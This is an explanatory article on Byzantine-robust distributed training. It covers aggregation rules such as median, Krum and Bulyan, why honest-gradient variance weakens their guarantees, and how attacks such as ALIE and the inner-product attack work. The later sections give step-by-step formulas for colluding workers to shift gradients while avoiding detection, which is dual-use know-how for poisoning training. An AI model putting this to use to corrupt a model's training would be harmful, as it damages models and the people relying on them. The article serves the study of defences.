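# Attacks on Byzantine-robust distributed learning that hide within the variance of honest gradients

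## Distributed training and the rules meant to survive bad workers

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train one machine learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results, through malfunction or malice. The server coordinating the training does not know which results are wrong, so it combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any minority, usually by discarding or outvoting values that lie far from the rest. From 2017 on, researchers published several such rules, with proofs that training still converges. In 2019 a different kind of attack appeared, in which the corrupted computers agree on a result that lies within the ordinary variation among the honest computers' results and send it round after round.

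### One round of training

Most large models learn by stochastic gradient descent. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry, or coordinate, per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. The method is called stochastic because each gradient comes from a small random sample of the data, a mini-batch, and is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data.

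*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard distributed setup, in which one server and n workers train a model in rounds.

1. The server sends the current parameters x to every worker.
2. Each worker i draws a mini-batch and computes a gradient g_i on it.
3. Each worker sends g_i to the server.
4. The server combines the n vectors into one by an aggregation rule F, and replaces x by x − γ · F(g_1, …, g_n), where γ is a small positive number called the learning rate.

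The scheme is synchronous: the server waits for every worker before it updates, and it treats a missing message as the zero vector. The aggregation rule F is ordinarily the plain average. If the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, each is correct on average, and averaging n of them divides the variance by n. In some papers the workers send updated parameters instead of gradients. After a single step, the server can compute either one from the other because it knows the worker's starting parameters and step size.

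Federated learning changes both the data and the amount of local work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, which hold text and photos that should not leave the device. Each phone keeps its data and sends only model updates to the server. Because one person's data do not represent the population, the workers' gradients would differ even if every worker used all of its data. In the simplest version, FedSGD, each participating phone computes one gradient, and the server averages the gradients, weighted by the number of examples on each phone. In FedAvg, each phone takes many gradient steps on its own data before returning the resulting parameters. This reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted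 updates among the practical problems they did not address.

### Byzantine workers and the plain average

The term "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. In distributed training, a Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything. A worker can become Byzantine by accident, through a stalled process or a biased share of the data. For their proofs, however, Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers cooperate and have access to the aggregation rule and every other worker's vector. The server is trustworthy, but it has at most an upper bound m on the number of Byzantine workers and no list of them.

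One such worker is enough to defeat the average. Suppose that a model has two parameters and that five honest workers send

(1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.3), (1.1, 2.1) and (0.9, 1.8).

The mean of the five honest workers' gradients is (1, 2). If a sixth worker sends (−11, −22), the average of all six becomes (−1, −2), a step of the same length in the opposite direction, and the loss goes up. The attacker can make the average of n vectors equal any vector U by sending n · U minus the sum of the other vectors. For U = (100, 0), it would send (595, −10). Blanchard and colleagues proved the same for every weighted average with nonzero weights.

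People now train large models on machines whose owners they do not know. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens by peers who could join and leave without anyone's approval. Each peer took 30 local steps per round and sent a compressed version of the change in its parameters. The server combined these contributions in a way close to a plain average, with two safeguards. A validator program scores a sample of the contributions by how much each one lowers the loss on small batches of data, and uses the scores to choose who takes part in the round. The system also scales the contributions relative to their median length, so that no single peer can dominate by size alone. In the example with six workers, that scaling alone would shrink (−11, −22) to about the length of an honest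 gradient. The average would then still point the right way, with about two thirds of the length it would have without the attack.

### Median and trimmed mean

The academic literature has mostly taken another route and replaced the average itself. The simplest replacement is the coordinate-wise median, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, call the marginal median. For each coordinate j the server outputs

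median{(g_1)_j, …, (g_n)_j},

where (g_i)_j is the j-th entry of worker i's vector. In the example the first coordinates, in order, are −11, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. With six values the median is the midpoint of the third and fourth, 0.95. The second coordinate gives 1.9. The server steps along (0.95, 1.9), very nearly the honest mean, and it would do exactly the same if the sixth worker had sent minus a million in both places.

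This works as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, or m ≤ ⌈n/2⌉ − 1, because the median then always lies between two honest values. No other rule can tolerate half or more. If three workers send (1, 2) and three send (−1, −2), the server cannot determine from the vectors which group is honest. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that a rule can keep its error within a fixed multiple of the disagreement among honest workers only if n > 2m.

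A median uses one or two values per coordinate and wastes the rest. Trimmed means keep more of them. For each coordinate j the server outputs

(1/|U_j|) · Σ (g_i)_j, summed over the workers i in U_j,

where U_j is the set of workers whose values survive the trimming in that coordinate. Three choices of U_j are in use:

- Xie and colleagues keep the n − m values nearest to the median, a rule they call "mean around median".
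- A stricter version, which forms the last step of the Bulyan rule described below, keeps only the n − 2m values nearest to the median.
- Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, remove the m largest and the m smallest values and keep the n − 2m in between, wherever the median lies.

With m = 1, mean around median drops only the outlier from the example, so it recovers (1, 2) exactly. The other two rules also drop one honest value in each coordinate and give (0.95, 1.925). Like the median, all three need the Byzantine workers to be in the minority.

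### Krum

Medians and trimmed means treat every coordinate separately and can therefore output a vector that no worker sent. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors and outputs one of them. Each worker i gets a score,

s_i = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖², summed over the n − m − 2 other vectors g_j nearest to g_i,

and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length.

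The restriction to near neighbours matters because two colluders can beat a simpler rule that chooses the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose there are seven workers and a single parameter. Five honest workers send 1, one colluder sends 601 and the other sends 101, which is the average of all seven values. The squared distances add up to 300,000 from 101 and 370,000 from an honest value, so the server would choose 101. The value 601 would not be chosen, but it pulls the average away from the honest values. Krum with m = 2 counts only the three nearest neighbours, so it chooses an honest value, which scores 0, over 101, which scores 30,000.

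For the six vectors in two dimensions, with m = 1, Krum again adds up three squared distances for each worker:

| Vector sent | Krum score |
|---|---|
| (1.0, 2.0) | 0.15 |
| (1.1, 2.1) | 0.25 |
| (1.2, 1.8) | 0.27 |
| (0.9, 1.8) | 0.27 |
| (0.8, 2.3) | 0.52 |
| (−11, −22) | about 2,143 |

The server picks (1.0, 2.0), which in this case happens to equal the honest mean.

Krum is designed for 2m + 2 < n, a slightly stricter condition than requiring Byzantine workers to be a minority. Under this condition, the number of neighbours used to score each vector, n − m − 2, is greater than m, so a Byzantine vector's score must include distances to honest vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule slightly to raise the limit to m < n/2. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest scores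 and so discards fewer honest vectors. In 2026, nine years after the rule appeared, Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

### Bulyan

A large change in one coordinate may barely affect the distance between whole vectors when there are many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest gradients vary with standard deviation 1 in each. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about two million. An attacker who copies an honest vector and changes one coordinate by 100 adds about 10,000 to its squared distance from the others, or half of one percent, so its score barely changes. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) and proposed a two-step remedy called Bulyan.

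1. The server applies Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector from the pool into a selection set, until the set holds n − 2m vectors.
2. In each coordinate, the server averages the n − 4m values of the selection set that lie nearest to the set's median.

Comparing whole vectors removes those that are far off overall, and the trimming afterwards removes a single extreme coordinate in a vector that passed. Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers in exchange, because it needs n ≥ 4m + 3 to ensure that honest vectors form a majority of the selection set even if every Byzantine vector is selected. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the set holds 27 vectors, at least 15 of them honest, and only three values per coordinate enter the final average.

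| Rule | Design limit on m | Limit for n = 51 | Output for the six vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0 | (−1, −2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | under n/2 | 25 | (0.95, 1.9) |
| Trimmed mean, all variants | under n/2 | 25 | (1, 2) or (0.95, 1.925) |
| Krum | under (n − 2)/2 | 24 | (1, 2) |
| Bulyan | at most (n − 3)/4 | 12 | needs seven workers for m = 1 |

### The assumption behind the rules

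Every rule in the table except the average removes the influence of values far from the others, in one coordinate or overall, and keeps the influence of values close to them. This design makes sense if harmful gradients must lie far from honest ones, and experiments of the time tested it with attacks of that kind. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues had 6 of 20 workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate, while the others trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Averaging failed, but mean around median trained the network as if there had been no attack.

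The proofs state the assumption differently. Blanchard and colleagues require the honest workers' gradients to be close to one another, but place no condition on what the Byzantine workers send to Krum. The standard deviation of an honest gradient, taken over all coordinates together and multiplied by a factor that depends on n and m, must be smaller than the length of the true gradient. With six workers and m = 1, the factor is about 4.1. The five honest vectors above have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the product is about 1.1. This is well below the true gradient's length of 2.2, so the condition holds. Krum may then select a Byzantine vector without serious harm, because any vector it selects must lie near the honest ones, which lie near the true gradient.

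The guarantee depends on agreement among the honest workers. Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness as the worst-case ratio of the squared error of the server's output to the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their own mean. No rule can bring this ratio below m/(n − 2m), where m of the n workers are bad. The error a rule can allow is therefore proportional to the honest spread, the natural variation among honest workers' gradients in one round.

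Yin and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that Byzantine machines can cause a significant loss by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect, but they were referring to standard training without a robust rule. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg argued that even with robust rules, small, well-chosen changes to many parameters, all within the spread of honest values, are enough to ruin a model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

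The denial does not reach every defence. One of the NeurIPS conference's reviewers of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) pointed to DRACO, a scheme built on redundant gradient computations, which assumes nothing about what Byzantine workers send. Another reviewer asked whether it was not a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. It would be, if the honest spread were wide only in contrived cases. The abstract that Baruch and colleagues published with the final paper makes an empirical claim, that the spread is wide enough even on simple datasets, and that attackers who see only their own workers' data can exploit it. The claim rests on four premises:

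1. Honest gradients spread widely compared with their mean. Otherwise a shift that stays inside the spread is too small to turn the update away from the right direction.
2. The attackers can estimate that spread from the workers they control. Otherwise they must spy on the honest workers, or guess and risk standing out.
3. The aggregation rules cannot reject what lies inside the spread. Otherwise the shifted gradients never reach the model.
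4. Small shifts do damage over many rounds. Otherwise the model absorbs them, as it absorbs the ordinary noise of mini-batches.

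## How widely honest gradients spread, and why that matters

The first of the four premises compares the length of the mean honest gradient, which the server ought to follow, with the distance of a typical honest gradient from that mean.

### The variance-to-norm ratio

Let μ_j and σ_j be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the honest gradients of one round, and let μ be the vector of all the means. The total variance of an honest gradient is

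V = σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_d²,

which is also the expected squared distance between an honest gradient and μ. Dividing V by the squared length of the mean gives the variance-to-norm ratio, V / ‖μ‖². For the five honest workers of the earlier example, σ_1 is about 0.16 and σ_2 about 0.21, so V is 0.07. The squared length of the mean (1, 2) is 5, and the ratio is 0.014.

The square root of the ratio compares a typical standard deviation with a typical mean. Its inverse is roughly how many standard deviations the update must shift in each coordinate to cancel the mean. At a ratio of 0.014, the shift is more than eight standard deviations, which any test would detect. At a ratio of 1, it is one standard deviation, and at a ratio of 100, it is a tenth of one.

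Batch size affects the ratio most directly. Averaging b independent examples divides the variance of a single example's gradient by b without changing the mean, so doubling the batch halves the ratio. But with a fixed computation budget, larger batches mean fewer training steps. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) derives the batch size that best balances these effects and shows that it increases with the fraction of Byzantine workers. Experiments with eight workers, of which zero, one or three were Byzantine, supported this result.

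The task also affects V, because V reflects how much gradients differ between examples. If half the examples have gradients that would increase a parameter and half have gradients that would decrease it, these cancel in the mean but still contribute to V. Harder tasks probably produce more such conflicts, but Baruch and colleagues claimed that the variance was high enough for their attack even on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

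The ratio also changes during training. As Xie, Koyejo and Gupta pointed out in *Fall of Empires* (2019), the mean gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches an optimum, but mini-batches still differ from one another. If the mean falls to a tenth of its length and V stays the same, the ratio rises a hundredfold, and batches would have to be a hundred times larger to bring it back down. A batch size that is large enough at the start will therefore be too small later, unless the model fits every example so well that the individual gradients also vanish.

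### The safety conditions and how rarely training meets them

The proofs for Krum, the median and Bulyan hold only while the ratio is small. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, set out the conditions side by side. Krum, and Bulyan when it uses Krum for its selection step, need

Krum's resilience proof requires the variance of honest gradients to be small relative to the squared norm of their mean. Suppose m of the n workers are Byzantine, μ is the expected honest gradient, and V is the expected squared distance of an honest gradient from μ. The condition is then 2κ · V < ‖μ‖², where κ = n − m + [m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)] / (n − 2m − 2). If honest gradients spread too widely to satisfy this condition, the proof no longer guarantees that Krum will resist an attack, including one that hides within their variance.

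The coordinate-wise median needs

(n − m) · V < ‖μ‖².

With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the fraction in κ is (444 + 5,472)/25, or about 237, and adding n − m = 39 gives κ ≈ 276. Krum's proof then requires V to be below about 1/551 of the squared mean norm, so the mean gradient must be more than 23 times as long as the typical deviation from it. The median's proof requires V to be below 1/39 of the squared mean norm, so the mean must be just over six times as long as the typical deviation. If the ratio of V to the squared mean norm were 100 for single examples, Krum would need batches of more than 55,000 examples, and the median would need more than 3,900. Krum's condition tightens quickly as m grows. With 24 Byzantine workers, the most Krum allows among 51, V must be below about 1/31,000 of the squared mean norm.

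El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked whether real training satisfies these conditions. They trained 440 models, 400 of them under attack, with Krum, the median or Bulyan as the defence. The attackers used either the inner-product attack described below or Baruch and colleagues' ALIE attack, which shifts every coordinate of the mean by a set number of standard deviations. Krum's condition never held in 394 of the 400 attacked runs. The other six runs all trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the conditions held for at most 4 of 3,000 steps. The variance was often at least ten times too large for every rule.

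The reviewer who called the paper by Baruch and colleagues tautological also wanted an analysis of the defences' working hypothesis, because the abstract attributed their failure to high variance among honest workers and the paper contained little more about it. The tautology complaint is logically right, since the attack refutes no theorem about Krum. But the figures above show that the hypothesis fails at nearly every step of ordinary image-classification training, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that training, and a designer who relied on it would have had no protection.

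The measurements come from runs under attack, and the attacks may have moved the models to parameters where honest gradients differ more than usual. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may work where its proof does not apply. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that lowering the ratio through worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, could be enough to defend training.

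### Noise added for privacy

Some workers widen the spread on purpose. Differential privacy is a guarantee that a worker's messages reveal little about any single example in its data, and the usual way to provide it is to add random noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of the gradient. This adds d · s² to V and nothing to μ. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, give the approximate amount needed in each step as

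s ≈ (2C / (bε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/p)).

Here C is the maximum length of a single example's gradient, b is the batch size, ε is the privacy budget (smaller is stricter), and p is a small tolerance in the privacy guarantee. With C = 1, b = 500, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.039 per coordinate. In a model with 100,000 parameters, this noise adds about 150 to V, while the mean gradient's length is at most 1. The ratio is therefore at least 150 from the first round, far above Krum's limit of 1/551.

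Larger batches help, but Guerraoui and colleagues proved that once workers add any such noise, no aggregation rule can satisfy a condition of this form throughout training, because the mean gradient vanishes near an optimum and the noise does not. They therefore required the condition only where the mean gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training then brings the gradient's length down only to about η. The smallest workable η² grows in proportion to the number of parameters and falls as the batch size grows. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, they obtained reasonable accuracy by retuning, chiefly with larger batches and a suitable aggregation rule. They have since referred readers to an improved analysis that uses a more general definition of resilience.

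### Close to the true gradient and pointing the wrong way

Newer proofs drop the limit on V and rely on the worst-case ratio that Bareilles and colleagues use, also called the robustness coefficient. For a rule with coefficient ρ,

‖output − mean honest gradient‖² ≤ ρ · V,

with V measured over the honest vectors that the server received.

A gradient step can fail to lower the loss even when the output's error is bounded. The step lowers the loss only if the output has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. A vector whose distance from the true gradient exceeds the true gradient's length can point the opposite way. The guarantee rules this out only while ρ · V is smaller than ‖μ‖². With 12 Byzantine workers among 51, the lower limit m/(n − 2m) makes ρ at least 12/27, or 0.44, so even the best possible guarantee of this kind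 no longer rules out a reversed update once the variance-to-norm ratio passes 2.25.

Xie and colleagues built their inner-product attack on this gap. Their smallest example has one parameter and five workers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, which shifts the median from 0.1 to −0.1. An honest worker sent −0.1, and it lies only one standard deviation (0.2) from the honest mean, but it has the opposite sign, so the model moves the wrong way.

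The general theorem covers the median when honest workers have a bare majority, n = 2m + 1. Suppose that the honest standard deviation is at least σ in every coordinate. If every coordinate of the mean satisfies

|μ_j| < σ / √(n − m − 1),

then the attackers can choose vectors that give the expected median a negative inner product with the true gradient. For 51 workers, 25 of them Byzantine, the mean must be smaller than σ/5 in every coordinate. The proof treats one coordinate at a time. If the mean is positive, the colluders send values below all the honest ones, and the median becomes the smallest honest value, which on average lies at least σ/√(n − m − 1) below the mean.

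That distance is a worst case over all distributions. If honest values are normally distributed, the smallest of 26 is on average about 2σ below the mean, so colluders can flip the median's sign at much larger means than the theorem covers. Smaller groups can also flip it later in training. Twelve colluders among 51 workers can make the median equal the 14th smallest of the 39 honest values, about 0.39σ below the mean, which flips the sign once the mean has shrunk below 0.39σ.

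Krum would discard large reversed gradients, so against it all the colluders send −ε times the honest mean, with a small ε. Xie and colleagues proved that Krum selects this vector when m of n = 2m + 3 workers are Byzantine, if there are enough honest workers and their gradients are neither too far from their mean nor too close to each other. With ε = 0.5, the proof requires more than 52 honest workers, and no two of their gradients can be closer than half the length of the mean. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, the attack began at the 100th pass through the data. Large reversed gradients from 12 Byzantine workers broke the median, and small ones from 11 broke Krum. These attackers knew the true gradient, knowledge that the ALIE attack does not require.

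### Sampling noise and heterogeneous data

So far V has been a single number, but it has two sources:

V = V_noise + V_data.

V_noise is the average variance that comes from drawing random mini-batches. V_data is the average squared distance between each worker's full-data gradient and the mean of those gradients. If every worker draws from the same distribution, V_data is practically zero and, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Distributed Learning*, attackers can exploit only the sampling noise. Averaging over larger batches or, with worker momentum, over successive rounds reduces that noise. It doesn't reduce V_data, because V_data is already calculated from all of each worker's data.

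Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separated the effect of differences in workers' data from that of small-batch noise. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers, comparing several robust rules with plain averaging. When the workers held very different digits and used batches of 64, the robust rules did worse than averaging, and worker momentum made almost no difference. When the workers held similar data and used batches of one image, the robust rules did much worse than averaging, but with momentum they nearly matched it.

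Heterogeneous data can thus make a robust rule fail even without an attack. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal case in which about half the workers hold the value +1 and the rest −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median output +1 or −1 because they select a typical worker's value, and no worker has a value near the mean. On a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before, 20 honest workers with differing data reached 98.8% accuracy with plain averaging, 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median. At the two lower accuracies, a model has learned only the two or three most common digits.

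An attacker can produce the same imbalance where none exists. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, every colluder copies the gradient of one chosen honest worker, so each Byzantine vector is a valid gradient when taken alone. With 5 colluders among 25 workers and a different part of the data on each honest worker, accuracy was 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, compared with about 90% for both when the workers' data were alike. The plain average stayed at 93%.

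### The error that heterogeneity leaves behind

When one worker's gradient looks strange, the server cannot tell whether the worker is malicious or has unusual data, so discarding the gradient may lose valuable information and keeping it may admit an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound based on this dilemma. If V_data can be as large as G², then for every training algorithm there are problems on which the squared length of the final gradient is at least on the order of δG², where δ is the fraction of Byzantine workers. More rounds and more data per round do not lower this bound.

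A fixed limit on V_data is unrealistic even for fitting a straight line. Allouah and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ and two workers whose gradients are θ and 0. The mean is θ/2 and V_data is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. They therefore work with the weaker assumption

V_data ≤ G² + B² · ‖μ‖²,

which the example satisfies with G = 0 and B = 1. Divided by ‖μ‖², the bound shows how much heterogeneity can add to the variance-to-norm ratio: up to B² even far from the optimum, plus a term G²/‖μ‖² that explodes near it. Under this assumption they proved that no algorithm can offer any guarantee once the Byzantine fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²). With B = 1, the limit falls from a half to a third. Below the limit, the unavoidable error in the loss is proportional to

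G² · m / (n − (2 + B²)m).

With 12 Byzantine workers among 51, the factor multiplying G² is 0.44 when B² is 0, 0.8 when B² is 1, and 4 when B² is 2. When B² reaches 2.25, its denominator is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

The analysis by Ruan and colleagues, from April 2026, combines both sources of spread. For a rule with robustness coefficient ρ, the squared gradient length settles at a level of the order of

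ρ(V_noise + G²) / (1 − ρB²),

where V_noise stands for an upper limit on the sampling variance. Worker momentum removes V_noise from this expression and leaves the rest. With the smallest possible coefficient, ρ = m/(n − 2m), what remains is exactly the factor that Allouah and colleagues found. Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so nobody can improve these levels for all rules with a given ρ at once. Their proof uses an artificial rule that makes the largest permitted error in every round, always in a harmful direction, and a particular rule such as the median may do better.

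If G is zero, a single model is optimal for every honest worker and the floor disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that models with enough parameters to fit all the data come close to this in practice. They proved that when G is zero, training can reach the exact optimum if B² is small enough for the fraction of Byzantine workers, because honest gradients increasingly agree towards the end of training and leave less room for an attack. Ruan and colleagues saw no such convergence in their tests, which used 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, heterogeneous data and very small batches. A gap to the attack-free average remained under every attack they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with worker momentum.

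### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

A server can also reduce the spread by averaging some of the gradients together before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the vectors, divides them into groups of s, and passes each group's average to the rule. This divides the variance among all-honest groups by s, but one Byzantine vector contaminates its whole group, so the Byzantine fraction can grow by a factor of s. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that with s = 2, a rule that normally withstands just under one half of Byzantine workers withstands only one quarter in the worst case. For example, 12 Byzantine workers among 51 can contaminate 12 of the resulting 26 groups. The median still has an honest majority, but Krum's requirement 2m + 2 < n fails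 because both sides equal 26. Under the mimic attack, groups of two raised accuracy from 37% to 53% with Krum and from 64% to 79% with the median.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector by the average of the n − m vectors nearest to it, itself included, and then applies the robust rule to the n averages. They proved that this changes a rule's robustness coefficient from ρ to at most

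(8m / (n − m)) · (ρ + 1),

which brings the remaining error down to the order of the lower bound for any rule whose ρ stays bounded. The constant is large, however. For 12 Byzantine workers among 51 the first factor is about 2.5, and the formula can promise an improvement only when fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine.

In their experiments, mixing helped well beyond that range. They trained on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and used very heterogeneous data and worker momentum throughout. The table shows the best test accuracy reached during training, in percent. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

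| Rule | ALIE, rule alone | ALIE, bucketing | ALIE, mixing | Inner product, rule alone | Inner product, bucketing | Inner product, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 45 | 78 | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Median | 69 | 56 | 81 | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 76 | 56 | 79 | 70 | 43 | 80 |

Krum alone was no more accurate than guessing among ten digits. Bucketing partly improved it but made the median and the trimmed mean less accurate against ALIE, presumably because 4 of the 9 groups could be contaminated. These two rules give the same results after bucketing because trimming four values from each end of nine leaves only the median. Mixing gave the best result in every row under both attacks, but accuracy was still about 17 to 28 points below the attack-free level. The computation mixing requires also grows with the square of the number of workers.

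Researchers still use nearest-neighbour mixing, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies it before each of its robust rules. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) also rate it as more protective than bucketing, but they report that existing defences still weaken markedly on heterogeneous data and that models may not converge at all under the strongest attacks. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested Krum without this mixing on strongly heterogeneous CIFAR-10. Its accuracy averaged 26 to 28% across attacks, lower than that of the simple median. They attribute this to Krum's assumption that honest updates cluster tightly.

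## How far a gradient can be shifted without looking like an outlier

Colluders who hide in the honest spread must shift their gradients far enough to have an effect, but not so far that the server discards them. In the ALIE attack, named after *A Little Is Enough*, they choose the size of the shift by counting workers. They limit the shift in each coordinate so that enough honest values should still lie beyond theirs to make their own value the median.

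### The steps of the attack

Baruch and colleagues treat each coordinate separately. In every round the attack runs as follows.

1. Each corrupted worker computes an honest gradient on its own data.
2. The colluders calculate the mean and standard deviation of these gradients in each coordinate j, and take them as estimates of μ_j and σ_j.
3. They compute s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m, the number of honest workers that must lie beyond the shifted value.
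4. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, they look up z_max, the largest z at which s honest workers should still lie beyond μ_j + zσ_j.
5. Every colluder sends the same vector, with μ_j + zσ_j in coordinate j, for some z up to z_max.

The term ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ is the smallest majority of n workers. If m colluders send the shifted value and the values of s honest workers happen to lie beyond it, a majority of values are at or above the shifted value, so the median cannot be lower. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) calls these s honest workers "supporters". Their mini-batches happen to give high values in that coordinate, and the supporters may be different workers in the next coordinate or round.

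In the first example, the five honest workers' gradients have mean (1, 2) and standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.21. Suppose two colluders who know these figures join them. With n = 7 and m = 2, s is 2, so two of the five honest values must lie beyond the shift. In a normal distribution, two fifths of the values lie more than 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the colluders use z = 0.25 and both send (1.04, 2.05). The coordinate-wise median of all seven vectors is then (1.04, 2.05), compared with (1, 2) for the honest workers alone. The update changes by about 3% because the variance-to-norm ratio is 0.014. At a ratio of 100, the same z would add a shift 2.5 times as long as the mean gradient.

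Baruch and colleagues add zσ_j to the mean, while many later papers, including one by Özfatura and colleagues, subtract it. The signs differ partly because workers in the original attack send updated parameters, x − γg, rather than gradients. Adding z standard deviations to the mean parameters therefore has the same effect as subtracting zσ_j from the mean gradient. The normal distribution is symmetric, so z_max is the same either way.

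### Two formulas for the largest shift

Let Φ(z) be the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. In their preprint of February 2019, Baruch and colleagues choose z_max as the largest z with

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues found it unclear what the algorithm was maximising, and suggested

Φ(z) ≤ (n − m − s)/(n − m).

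The second version fits the argument better because all s supporters must be honest workers, of which there are n − m. The fraction of honest values beyond the shift must therefore be s/(n − m). The preprint divides s by the total number of workers instead, which makes the required fraction too small and z_max too large.

The table gives the results of both formulas for the preprint's example, with 24 colluders among 50 workers, and for its MNIST experiments, with 12 colluders among 51 workers. The last two columns assume normally distributed honest values and exact estimates of μ_j and σ_j.

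| n and m | s | Formula | z_max | Honest workers expected beyond it | Chance of at least s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 24 | 2 | (n − s)/n | 1.75 | 1.0 | 28% |
| 50 and 24 | 2 | (n − m − s)/(n − m) | 1.43 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 51 and 12 | 14 | (n − s)/n | 0.60 | 10.7 | 16% |
| 51 and 12 | 14 | (n − m − s)/(n − m) | 0.36 | 14.0 | 56% |

Papers differ in which of the two formulas they use for the ALIE attack. *FedGEMS* (2021) uses the one from the preprint, while Özfatura and colleagues and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) use the one that counts only honest workers.

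### What the formula guarantees

For the example with 50 workers, Baruch and colleagues write that enough honest workers will lie beyond the shifted value "with high probability". At z = 1.75, the probability is only 28% in any one coordinate. The corrected formula makes the expected number of such workers equal to s, the number the colluders need, which raises the probability to somewhat above 50%. To control the median in 95% of coordinates, the colluders would have to lower z to about 0.95.

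Against the median, though, colluders lose little by overshooting. Raising some values never lowers the median, so if too few honest values lie above the colluders' values, the server outputs an honest value below theirs. With 12 colluders among 51 workers, that value is still about 0.39σ above the honest mean, however far they overshoot. Beyond roughly z_max, a larger shift therefore stops moving the median further. Staying near z_max matters more against rules that discard inputs by their distance from the others, such as mean around median and Krum, although the formula for z_max was not derived for the whole-vector distances that Krum uses.

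The preprint's experiments used shifts well above this limit. On MNIST, 12 of 51 workers were corrupted and z was 1.5, which is two and a half times the preprint's z_max for that case and four times the corrected one. Baruch and colleagues explain that they kept z at or below 1.5 to leave room for errors in estimating μ_j and σ_j, but they measured that margin from 1.75, which is the value for 24 colluders. At 1.5σ, one would expect fewer than three of the 39 honest workers to lie beyond the shift. The colluders need 14 there to set the median of all 51 values, so they practically never do. The attack still lowered accuracy, which the formula does not explain.

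The argument is better for Bulyan, because its trimming step operates only on the 27 vectors in the selection set. If all 12 colluders are selected, they make up nearly half of that set, so s is again 2, and z_max is 1.45 by the preprint's formula or 1.11 by the corrected one.

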